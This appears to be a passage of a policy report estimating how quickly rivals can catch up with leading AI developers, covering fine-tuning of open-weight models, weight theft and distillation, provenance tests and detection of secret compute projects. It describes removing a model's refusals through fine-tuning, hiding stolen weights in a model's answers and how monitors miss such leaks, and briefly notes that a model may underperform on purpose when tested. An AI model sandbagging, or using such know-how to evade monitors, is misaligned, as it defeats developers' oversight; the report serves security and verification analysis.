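The formula used earlier for copied methods converts these gains into months. If methods improve sixfold a year and compute grows fivefold, the two together grow 30-fold a year, and a gain of k equals ln k / ln 30 years of general progress. A gain of 5 equals about six months, and a gain of 20 about eleven. A rival would need a gain of about 7 to catch up on one task with a leader seven months ahead.

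That figure is within the range Davidson and colleagues found, but a rival today would probably gain less. The models they studied had received little training beyond the initial stage. Before releasing a model, developers now train it to use tools and reason step by step, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from this later training. A rival that downloads such a model already has many of the gains in the table, and so does the leader.

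### Trying to add new skill

OpenAI tested how dangerous someone else could make its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and at least $1 million worth of chip time, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They played the attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly 0% without making it less capable. Then they trained it in biology and hacking.

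For biology, the researchers let gpt-oss browse the web during training and gave it both public and internal datasets. They also had OpenAI's o3 insert mistakes into laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The model improved substantially on many tests, but it was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, despite training on that task. It beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's four internal tests, by one point. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing, so the study is weaker evidence of new biological skill than the test scores suggest.

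To improve the model's hacking, the researchers trained it on 264 capture-the-flag hacking puzzles like the ones AISI uses, then tested it on harder, professional-level puzzles. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, it never succeeded without hints. Other methods, such as training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, added at most four percentage points.

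Wallace and colleagues think the model failed mostly because of general weaknesses. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work on long tasks, so training it on a few hundred hacking puzzles added little.

That result may not hold for newer models. Kimi K3 has finished AISI's 32-step network attack once, so reinforcement learning would have some successes to build on. AISI estimates that an attempt with GLM-5.2 costs $46. At that price, a round of 640 attempts would cost about $29,000 and 50 rounds about $1.5 million, not including the training itself. A rival would also need many different practice networks, because a model trained on only one might just learn its layout.

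Other results suggest larger gains, but none of them isolates the effect of fine-tuning. Wei's *The “Bubble” of Risk* (2025) describes Princeton experiments that raised an AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking puzzles by more than 40%, with eight hours on one chip or the equivalent, for about $36. But fine-tuning the agent on its own successful attempts was only one of five strategies, and repeatedly improving the prompts showed the most potential. ABP Live's *OpenAI Says Its Next AI Models Could Create ‘High’ Cyber Threats* (2025) reports that OpenAI's score on capture-the-flag puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. A developer can evidently make very large gains in three months, but the scores don't show how much came from further training on hacking.

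Some groups openly build specialised hacking models on other developers' weights. WhiteRabbitNeo (2024) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, on 1.7 million samples of security data, up from 100,000 for its early models. It advertises the resulting model as "uncensored". The project's score on a general programming test rose from 75 to 85, but that test doesn't measure hacking, and part of the gain may have come from starting with a newer model. The project mainly shows that a small group can collect this much data. A military or intelligence agency could do the same with better data and would have little reason to publish its results.

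### The released version and the private one

Outsiders usually test the version of a model that its developer released, which may be weaker than the version the developer keeps. On one test of questions about biological threats in OpenAI's study, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model therefore failed twice as often. Nobody has independently verified the scores. Without a measure of how fast scores on this test normally rise, the gap can't be converted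 into months of progress.

The restrictions on Moonshot's new Kimi model seem to involve more than refusals. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking material, but not general programming, from two stages of training. Someone who downloads the weights would have to teach the model what it missed, and it isn't clear how hard that would be. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant as other defences did to learning the subject later. But filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, and the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Filtering may be especially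 difficult for hacking because attackers, defenders and ordinary programmers need many of the same skills.

Moonshot itself has already trained the stronger version, so it doesn't need to restore anything. Chinese law may soon give developers another reason to keep such versions private. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that help find software flaws. If the rules take effect, foreign testers may see only the weaker versions of Chinese models.

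A model may also underperform on purpose when it can tell that somebody is testing it.

### Fine-tuning a model before judging it

An evaluator can narrow the gap by fine-tuning the model as a rival would before testing it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss before releasing the weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach the company's "High" risk level in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025) externally reviewed the method but didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

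Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such tests before release. Government testers sometimes do part of this testing. For example, when UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they switched off the American models' external safeguards. Doing so reveals more of what a model can already do, but doesn't measure what further training would add.

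Even a thorough test of this kind shows only what one team got the model to do. Wallace and colleagues had a fairly small set of training tasks, which included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools and didn't try adding the filtered biology text back through more pre-training. But few attackers have training software as good as OpenAI's. The result probably overstates what a criminal group could have done with gpt-oss in 2025 and may understate what a leading developer or a government could have done.

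The estimate also goes out of date, because a rival can apply next year's fine-tuning techniques to a model it downloaded today. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest that developers and regulators leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. If fine-tuning is worth six months of general progress on some task, a regulator that waits for a released model to reach that level may act six months late. Nobody yet knows how large the buffer should be. According to the Singapore Consensus, it is unclear how to rigorously estimate the worst a model could do after realistic tampering.

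### From fine-tuning to months

None of these studies measured L directly, but their costs give some idea of it. At the price in Wei's experiment, about $4.50 for an hour on one chip, $1 million buys about 220,000 chip-hours. A rival with 1,000 chips would use that up in about nine days. Wallace and colleagues assumed a seven-figure budget, and $9 million, near the top of that range, would run the same chips for about twelve weeks. Preparing the tasks and testing the results would add time. The estimates in the table are rough judgements for a rival that already has the weights and knows how to train large models.

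| What the rival wants | What it needs | Rough L | What would reveal it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that no longer refuses | a few examples | hours to days | testing a version without refusals |
| A skill the model has but rarely shows | good examples, or reliable grading | days to weeks | a small amount of fine-tuning |
| A new skill, with practice tasks and grading ready | $1 million or more of chip time | weeks to about three months | repeating the rival's training |
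| A new skill that is hard to practise or grade | new data, experts, perhaps real experiments | no estimate | unclear |

Hacking fits the third row because a computer can grade millions of attempts. Biology is harder because OpenAI needed data from specialists, and a computer can't check whether a new laboratory procedure works. The studies don't show how long a rival would need to collect such data, or whether more training would eventually make up for not having it.

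They also imply very little about a rival whose private model is better than any model outsiders can test. An evaluator can fine-tune a public model to estimate how capable others could make it, but that won't show how good the private model is.

Suppose a rival downloads an open-weight model on the day of its release and spends three months secretly training it to break into networks. If evaluators run similar training and convince their government of the threat two months after release, warning time is one month. If they test only the released version, they may find nothing. The first sign might then be an attack that somebody recognises a month after the rival's version is ready, which makes warning time −1 month.

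An undisclosed fine-tuning project would be easy to miss, because it might need only a few weeks on 1,000 chips, and the finished model might not reveal which model it started from. Disclosure rules that apply only above a compute threshold may not help either, because, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, removing a model's safeguards takes too little compute to reach any significant threshold.

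## Can a developer detect theft, copying or a model derived from its own?

A developer can detect some thefts and copies, but often not before the rival has something it can use. Developers have caught, within weeks or months, companies that were copying their models' answers through public services. They can also slow a theft of weights enough to have a chance of stopping it. If a rival releases a model, statistical tests may show which model it was derived from, but by then the rival has the capability.

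### Slowing a theft down

Copying S bytes over a connection that carries r bits a second takes 8S / r seconds. At 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection, copying 1 TB of weights takes about 2.2 hours. A developer can make copying take longer by capping how much data can leave the computers holding the weights.

| Size of the weights | 1 gigabit a second | 1 megabit a second | 5 kilobits a second |
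|---|---|---|---|
| 70 GB (70 billion parameters at one byte each) | 9 minutes | 6.5 days | 3.5 years |
| 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 3 months | 51 years |
| 10 TB | 22 hours | 2.5 years | about 500 years |

The cap has to cover all the servers together. If 10,000 servers can each send 5 kilobits a second, a thief who controls all of them can take 1 TB in less than two days.

A cap on transfer speed gives the developer more time to notice a theft, though it doesn't detect one. If a transfer takes three months and the developer discovers it after two, the developer can cut the connection while the thief has only two thirds of the weights, which are probably of little use. But if the theft stays hidden for two years, which RAND's experts would consider quite possible, the transfer will finish long before the developer discovers it.

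Strict caps on outgoing data suit computers that hold internal models, because few people need to get data out of them. Servers that answer customers are harder to protect. A cap of five kilobits a second allows only about 150 tokens a second, enough for a few conversations, while a large service may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day. Someone who controls such a server could hide pieces of the weights in its answers by slightly changing their wording. Filters that look for long strings of numbers or improbable text would probably miss this, because the answers still read naturally.

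### Checking that the model wrote its own answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model would have produced the answers that leave the server. The software that runs a model uses random numbers to pick each token from the model's probabilities, and it generates those numbers from a seed, a starting value that makes the sequence repeatable. If the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed, a separate trusted server can redo a random sample of the work and compare the tokens. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the trusted server can check all the tokens at once.

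Even untampered answers don't always match, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and a tiny difference can change which token the software picks when two are almost tied. The check therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can hide data in them. If the thief could choose any token from a vocabulary of 131,072, each mismatch would carry log₂(131,072) = 17 bits.

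Rinberg and colleagues estimate how likely ordinary rounding is to explain each token, and flag the tokens it is very unlikely to explain. On an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the amount of data a thief could smuggle out through the model's answers by more than 99.5%. If a service sends out 1,000 GB a day, stealing a 1 TB model this way would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

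That 200-day delay could remove the whole benefit of the theft. The thief would need perhaps another month to set up the model, for a total of about seven and a half months. A rival that is normally seven months behind would by then have an equally good model of its own.

The estimate assumes that the thief does not control the trusted server, alter the logs or predict which answers the developer will check. The method blocks most theft by one route, but a capable thief would look for another. Rinberg and colleagues do not cover thieves who carry off a storage device or copy the weights through an employee's laptop.

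False alarms are also a problem. Rinberg and colleagues give the false-positive rate as below 1% in their abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. In 100,000 checks, the first rate could produce up to 1,000 false alarms and the second about 10. Their method also does not specify how a security team should combine many weak signals to decide whether to act.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, address that gap. They found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so a mismatch alone says little. Their monitor keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each answer it multiplies the score by

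1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ determines how strongly each answer counts.

Suppose q is 10% and λ is 5. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. For honest traffic the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not rise on average. Four suspicious answers in a row would take it from 1 to 915, past the alarm threshold of 200. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches that threshold is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q brings the total false-alarm risk to at most 1%. The actual monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of suspicious, and adjusts λ as it goes.

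Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open-weight models. When the simulated thief didn't know the seeds, the alarm sounded every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and honest traffic never set it off. If a developer checks one answer in 1,000, it takes about 14,000 answers to make 14 checks, and a busy service could send that many within minutes. They also tested an alarm that sounds at the first token the earlier method classes as dangerous. It never detected this thief and went off on all the honest traffic.

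A thief who knows the seeds can imitate honest errors much better. On one model, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On another, it missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token in every test of 250 answers. At four bytes per token, 1,000 GB of output a day is about 250 billion tokens, so leaking a 1 TB model at 0.030 bits per token would take nearly three years. Leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or a few long answers. The method therefore protects large files much better than small secrets, which could include a short training recipe.

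Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both papers, though that doesn't mean Anthropic uses either method. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the thefts were simulated. Nobody has published a test against a real intruder, so these results don't show how long it takes to detect thefts in general.

### How developers recognise distillation

Copying answers is easier to observe, because the copier has to send requests to the developer it is copying from. Each request may look ordinary. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which many customers might send. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

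The developer then has to link the accounts to one another. Anthropic says it linked the alleged DeepSeek accounts through shared payment methods, identical usage patterns and coordinated timing. It also compares internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and other companies sometimes confirm that they have seen the same users. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the American agencies' September advisory, such as accounts that are active around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

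Copiers can weaken these signs by spreading out their requests. According to Anthropic, one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Some campaigns also use several cloud providers, so no single company sees all the traffic. Anthropic and the agencies therefore want developers and cloud companies to share what they find.

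Legal proceedings can also reveal copying. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

### How long detection has taken

The alleged distillation campaigns provide rare real-world evidence of how long detection takes. The table uses dates from Anthropic, news reports and the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies' dates are approximate and cover several developers' models, so a row may combine more than one campaign.

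| Accused company | Campaign began | Someone had detected it | Allegation became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | late 2024 or earlier | by early 2025 | early 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | mid-2025 or earlier | by February 2026 | 23 February 2026 |
| MiniMax | late 2025 | before MiniMax released the model | 23 February 2026 |
| Alibaba | late 2025 | no date | 8 September 2026 |
| StepFun | late 2025 | no date | 8 September 2026 |
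| Alibaba | 22 April 2026 | by 10 June 2026 | 24 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | May 2026 | by August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Moonshot AI, copying Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 or later | no date | 8 September 2026 |
| Z.ai | by mid-2026 | no date | 8 September 2026 |

In early 2025 OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated.

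Only the Alibaba campaign of April 2026 has an exact starting date. Anthropic wrote to the senators 49 days after it began, though the company may have noticed the campaign well before that. The public learned of it after 63 days, when *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported the letter. If collecting the answers and training on them together take twelve weeks, as in the earlier example, Anthropic had at least five weeks of warning and the public had three.

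Anthropic also says it caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, so Anthropic had some warning. The public had no warning about Kimi K3, because the agencies published their allegation six to ten weeks after Moonshot released the model.

These delays are probably shorter than the true average, because campaigns that nobody has detected aren't in the table. They are also a poor guide to stolen weights, because a developer that identifies a distillation campaign can search its logs to find when it began, but someone who steals weights may leave no such record.

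### Stopping a campaign after detecting it

Detection doesn't necessarily stop the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to an account of the report by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. This total overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the two can't be added. But the letter's total was only 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, which suggests that much of the activity came after Anthropic had identified Alibaba.

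The accounts were also busier than those in the campaign Anthropic had described in June. Anthropic now counted more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, compared with an average of 26 in the earlier campaign. Accounts this busy should be easier to detect, but they can collect a great deal of data before the developer blocks them.

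Banning accounts has a limited effect because resellers replace them. Anthropic has introduced stricter checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which copiers often exploited. The agencies recommend less visible measures against suspected copiers, which include giving them shorter reasoning, varying the style of answers or sending their requests to a weaker model. For confirmed copiers, Help Net Security reports, the agencies suggest altering the answers without telling them. The copier then pays for worse training data and may not realise it.

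Some accounts suspected of copying will belong to honest customers. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. Secretly giving all of them worse answers would harm more than four honest customers for every copier. Developers therefore need several independent signs of copying before they degrade anyone's service, and waiting for those signs gives the copier more time.

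Copiers also adapt: according to NSA, CISA and FBI, some check the quality of answers for signs that a developer has tampered with them, and switch automatically to another supplier when one blocks them. New weaknesses also keep appearing. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI feature that let researchers move one model's reasoning to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

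No public data show how much the counter-measures reduce the value of copied answers. Even if the counter-measures work well, a developer can't take back the answers a rival has already saved.

### Comparing two models' weights

If a rival releases a model, a developer can run a provenance test to estimate whether it was derived from the developer's own. The strongest tests compare the weights directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes how to test whether two models started training from separate random weights. If they did, neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other.

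The test works because the order of units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the model's behavior. Two models trained from separate random starts would have similar units in the same positions only by chance, but a fine-tuned copy usually keeps the original's order.

A tester can therefore make, say, 999 copies of the first model, each with its units in a random order, and measure how similar each copy is to the suspect. If the original is more similar than every shuffled copy, the p-value is 1 in 1,000, meaning that two independent models would give such a result only once in 1,000 tests. A developer that compared its model with 1,000 unrelated ones would still expect about one false match, so a wide search needs many more copies or a follow-up test.

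These p-values are exact under the test's assumptions, whatever text either model was trained on. The test still works after one of the models has had a large amount of further training, so it should also work after fine-tuning, which usually changes the weights only slightly.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can alter its structure so that this test fails. The paper's second test is designed for such cases and can also find individual parts that two models share. It identified which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B, and it still works if someone retrains individual layers from scratch.

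Weight comparisons are practical for checking many Chinese developers' models because the leading ones are mostly open-weight. An American developer could check such a model soon after its release without the Chinese company's cooperation. But the comparison would not reveal distillation, because a distilled model can start from its own random weights and would then appear independent.

### Testing a model through its answers

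If a rival only lets others query its model, a tester can't see the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a way to test where a model came from without them. A palimpsest is a manuscript with new writing over partly erased older text. Similarly, a language model tends to remember text from late in its training slightly better than earlier text.

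A developer that trained its model on randomly shuffled text knows the order of the passages. It can measure the probability a suspect model assigns to many of those passages and check whether later ones tend to score higher. An unrelated model may have been trained on the same passages, but its scores would correlate with that particular order only by chance, and the developer can calculate how likely such a correlation is.

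Even a very weak correlation can be enough evidence if the developer tests many passages. With n passages, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 1/√n. For a million passages that is 0.001, so a correlation of 0.006 would be six times the typical size, and chance would produce one that high only about once in a billion tests. With 10,000 passages, the correlation would have to be 0.06 to be equally convincing. Fine-tuning weakens the traces of earlier training, so testing a heavily modified model would probably require more passages.

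The method works best if the rival's service returns the probabilities its model assigns to text, but many services return only the text. The developer also needs a reliable record of the order in which its own model saw the training data, so it has to keep one before it suspects a theft.

### The model beneath Composer 2

In the best-known case of 2026, an accidental leak revealed a model's origin before anyone needed a statistical test. On 19 March, the American company Cursor, which makes software for programmers, launched its Composer 2 model. Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* says that the announcement mentioned further training but not the starting model, and that a leaked model identifier then pointed to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed the connection, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports,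 and the dispute was over in less than 24 hours.

According to BestHub's *Is Cursor's Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot's staff had also compared tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, and found that Composer 2's was identical to Kimi's. The match suggested that Composer 2 was derived from Kimi but didn't prove it, because a developer can copy a public tokenizer and still train its own weights. Cursor settled the question by admitting that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi.

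Composer 2 is an example of fine-tuning from an undisclosed starting model, Kimi K2.5. The model wasn't stolen, since anyone could download Kimi K2.5, although its licence requires large commercial users to display the name. The changes were large. A Cursor executive said publicly that only about a quarter of the computing work behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own programming test, compared with 44.2 for its predecessor and 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

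Outsiders identified the base model within a day of the launch, but by then Cursor's customers were already using the new model. A more careful company would have removed the identifier, and detection would then have depended on tests like those above.

### Models that stay private

All provenance tests need either a finished model or its answers, so they can't warn of a capability that the rival uses in private first. If a rival fine-tunes stolen weights, uses the model secretly for four months and then releases it, a test that takes one day gives a warning time of about −4 months. The result could still prove the theft, support sanctions and prompt the developer to find out how the thief got in before its next model is stolen.

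If the rival never releases the model, nobody outside can run the test. An intelligence service that stole weights to break into foreign networks would have good reason to keep them secret. Its victims might recover some text or code that the model wrote, but they would first have to notice the attack and suspect that a stolen model was used.

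## What can outsiders see of a secret AI project?

If a rival keeps its new model private, outsiders can't run provenance tests on it, so they have to look for signs of the project itself. A foreign government can search satellite images for new buildings, estimate electricity use, track chip sales and researchers, intercept messages and recruit informants. It would probably notice a new site built to train a leading model from scratch but miss the fine-tuning of a stolen model, which might need only a hundredth of the chips and power.

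### How big a project has to be

How much there is to see depends mostly on how much computing the project needs. If a training run takes C FLOP in total and lasts t seconds, and each chip does r useful FLOP a second, the rival needs

C / (r × t)

chips. Suppose the run takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Suppose also that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The rival then needs about 145,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 200 MW. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a slightly lower power figure, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s.

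By the same calculation, a fine-tuning run that uses 1% of the FLOP, near the top of the typical range, would need about 1,450 chips and 2 MW.

| Project | Chips per site | Power per site |
|---|---|---|
| Large training run, one site, 100 days | 145,000 | 200 MW |
| Same run, one site, a full year | 40,000 | 55 MW |
| Same run, 20 sites, 100 days | 9,400 | 13 MW |
| Fine-tuning, one site, 100 days | 1,450 | 2 MW |
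| Running a stolen model with 10 trillion parameters | 71 | 0.1 MW |

A rival can use a smaller site if it trains for longer. Stretching the large run to a year cuts the power to about 55 MW but adds almost nine months to L. The version with 20 sites assumes that coordinating them takes 30% more computing, which Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily afford. Google had already trained one of its Gemini models across several data centres by the time they wrote.

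The site needed to train a given capability also shrinks. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each year chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt and training methods become about three times as efficient. At those rates, a capability that takes 200 MW to train today would take about 9 MW in two years. Leading developers will probably keep building larger sites, but a follower seeking only today's capability won't need one.

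### Satellite images

Satellite images work best on large construction sites in known locations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two such sites with what companies and utilities said about them.

The first site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On 15 October 2024 the construction company Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre there, with 20 halls of 5 MW each, and said it had broken ground. A free image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site, which supports the claim that work had begun. An image from 3 May, more than five months before the announcement, already showed two fenced construction yards, but nothing in it indicated that a data centre would be built there.

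Khazna's later claims were less accurate. On 21 April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It had also promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The original promise was never very plausible, because most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning.

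A government that trusted the first announcement would have expected the new capacity more than a year too early. Images can therefore correct an estimate of L as well as reveal a project. Work at Ajman was first visible 31 months before the first phase was due to finish, and anyone who recognised it then would have a long warning.

The second site is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI runs about 200,000 AI chips. Images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third was about as large as the 150 MW substation, so the analyst inferred that it would supply about the same amount. This estimate matches the utility's May 2025 statement that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a substation for it was under construction.

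Cooling equipment gives a second estimate of a site's power. Epoch AI counts the chillers and cooling towers in an image and calculates the power from how much heat they can remove. For Colossus this gives 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. At 1.4 kW per chip, that is 140,000 to 360,000 chips. A rival with that many could finish the large training run in 40 to 100 days, so the estimate shows that the run is possible but not how soon it would finish.

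Images were more useful for checking compliance with a specific rule. xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but photographs taken from a plane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones. A satellite image from October shows 12, fewer than the 15 permanent turbines authorities had approved by then.

In both cases the analyst knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists warns that images may not be enough to find an unknown data centre, because many data centres look like other large buildings. A nearby substation may serve somebody else, and some designs have no visible cooling equipment. The method suits sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, so it would cover the 200 MW project but not the 13 MW or 2 MW ones. Searching is also expensive for anyone without their own satellites. Commercial images start at about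 $15 per square kilometre, so one set of images covering China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost roughly $144 million.

Satellite images are most informative during construction, when the foundations may show where the racks of servers will go. Once the roof is on, an ordinary satellite can't see how many chips are inside. Thermal images might show whether the site is running. HotSat-2, a satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, but the Federation has not yet tested this on data centres. No image shows whether the chips are training a hacking model or answering customers' questions.

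### Electricity and hidden sites

A 200 MW site is hard to connect to a power grid without anyone noticing. The utility may have to build a substation before the chips can run, as in Memphis, and many people outside the AI company would know about it. A secretive government can stop its utilities from publishing such plans, but it can't easily hide the power lines.

Electricity use is better evidence of a project's size than of its purpose. Factories can use just as much, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of data centre power went to work other than AI. A 2 MW fine-tuning project could share a building with ordinary servers. When they wrote, about 500 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 10 MW, and the project would use less than a fifth of the capacity of any of them.

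A state could also power a site without using the grid. The appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state that has such reactors might secretly power even a large site.

A secret data centre could be underwater or underground. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site could house the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult underwater. Heat would rarely reveal the site except in very shallow or calm water, but underwater microphones and robotic submarines might find it, and maintenance crews would be visible. A data centre in a disused mine would be much easier to maintain,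 and the builders could pass off the construction as mining. It may be easier to find than an underwater site once finished, but harder to recognise during construction.

### Chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, so it is easier to count them as they leave the factory than to look for them afterwards. Purchases also come before training, so they are an early sign of a project. If a company with no known data centre orders 145,000 chips, a foreign government has good reason to ask where the chips are going.

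The existing count of AI chips has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which leaves roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Most of those may well be doing ordinary work for unidentified owners. But a million chips would be enough for almost seven of the large training runs at once, or nearly 700 of the fine-tuning runs. According to the paper, a site with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal but can't be ruled out.

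Smuggling makes chip counts less reliable because the recorded buyer may not be the real one. Lost chips are hard to find because from a distance they look like any other computer equipment. When investigators uncover a smuggling network, they learn that someone badly wanted chips, but the buyer could be a secret military project or just a cloud company trying to get around export controls.

Chip purchases are also a poor sign of fine-tuning. A company that already owns 100,000 chips can assign 1,450 of them to a secret project without buying anything, and a company that owns none could rent them.

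### People and messages

Large AI projects involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors listed in the papers on three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff; 529 for Meta's Llama 3; and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Such projects also need builders, suppliers and maintenance workers. Any of these people might talk, and some would know the project's purpose, which satellite images and chip counts can't show.

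Researchers' moves can be an even earlier sign than a building. If several well-known specialists leave their jobs, stop publishing and move to the same city, a new project may be starting. But people change jobs for many reasons, and a company can staff a secret project with people it already employs.

Intercepted messages can reveal a project while its managers are still discussing it. They can also mislead, because managers exaggerate, plans change, and a government that suspects interception can plant false messages. Informants can be unreliable too, since a junior engineer may know only one part of the project, and someone who wants money or asylum has a reason to exaggerate its importance. Baker and colleagues note that a state can gather such intelligence without the rival's cooperation, but they consider its effectiveness unclear. It has mattered a great deal in nuclear arms control,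 where the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how long a project could stay hidden. Suppose each of n staff members has an independent chance q of revealing the project in any given year. The first leak then comes after an average of about

1 / (n × q)

years. If q is 0.5%, which is an invented figure, a project with 287 people stays secret for about eight months and one with 1,254 people for about two. A team of 20 stays secret for ten years on average, and the chance that it leaks during a four-month fine-tuning project is only about 3%.

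The real value of q could be much lower in a military project with careful vetting. At 0.05%, the 287-person project would stay secret for about seven years. A leak also has to reach a foreign government and convince it, so D would usually be longer than these figures. But the comparison between large and small teams doesn't depend on the exact value of q. Baker and colleagues add that AI may soon do much of the engineering, which would let a large project run with a small team.

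### Checking declared data centres

Governments could learn more if they agreed to inspect one another's data centres. Researchers have designed several such schemes, mostly to enforce a future treaty on AI development. The schemes generally start with each country declaring its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to confirm that the declared work actually ran, that nothing else ran on the same chips, and that the country has no undeclared large data centres.

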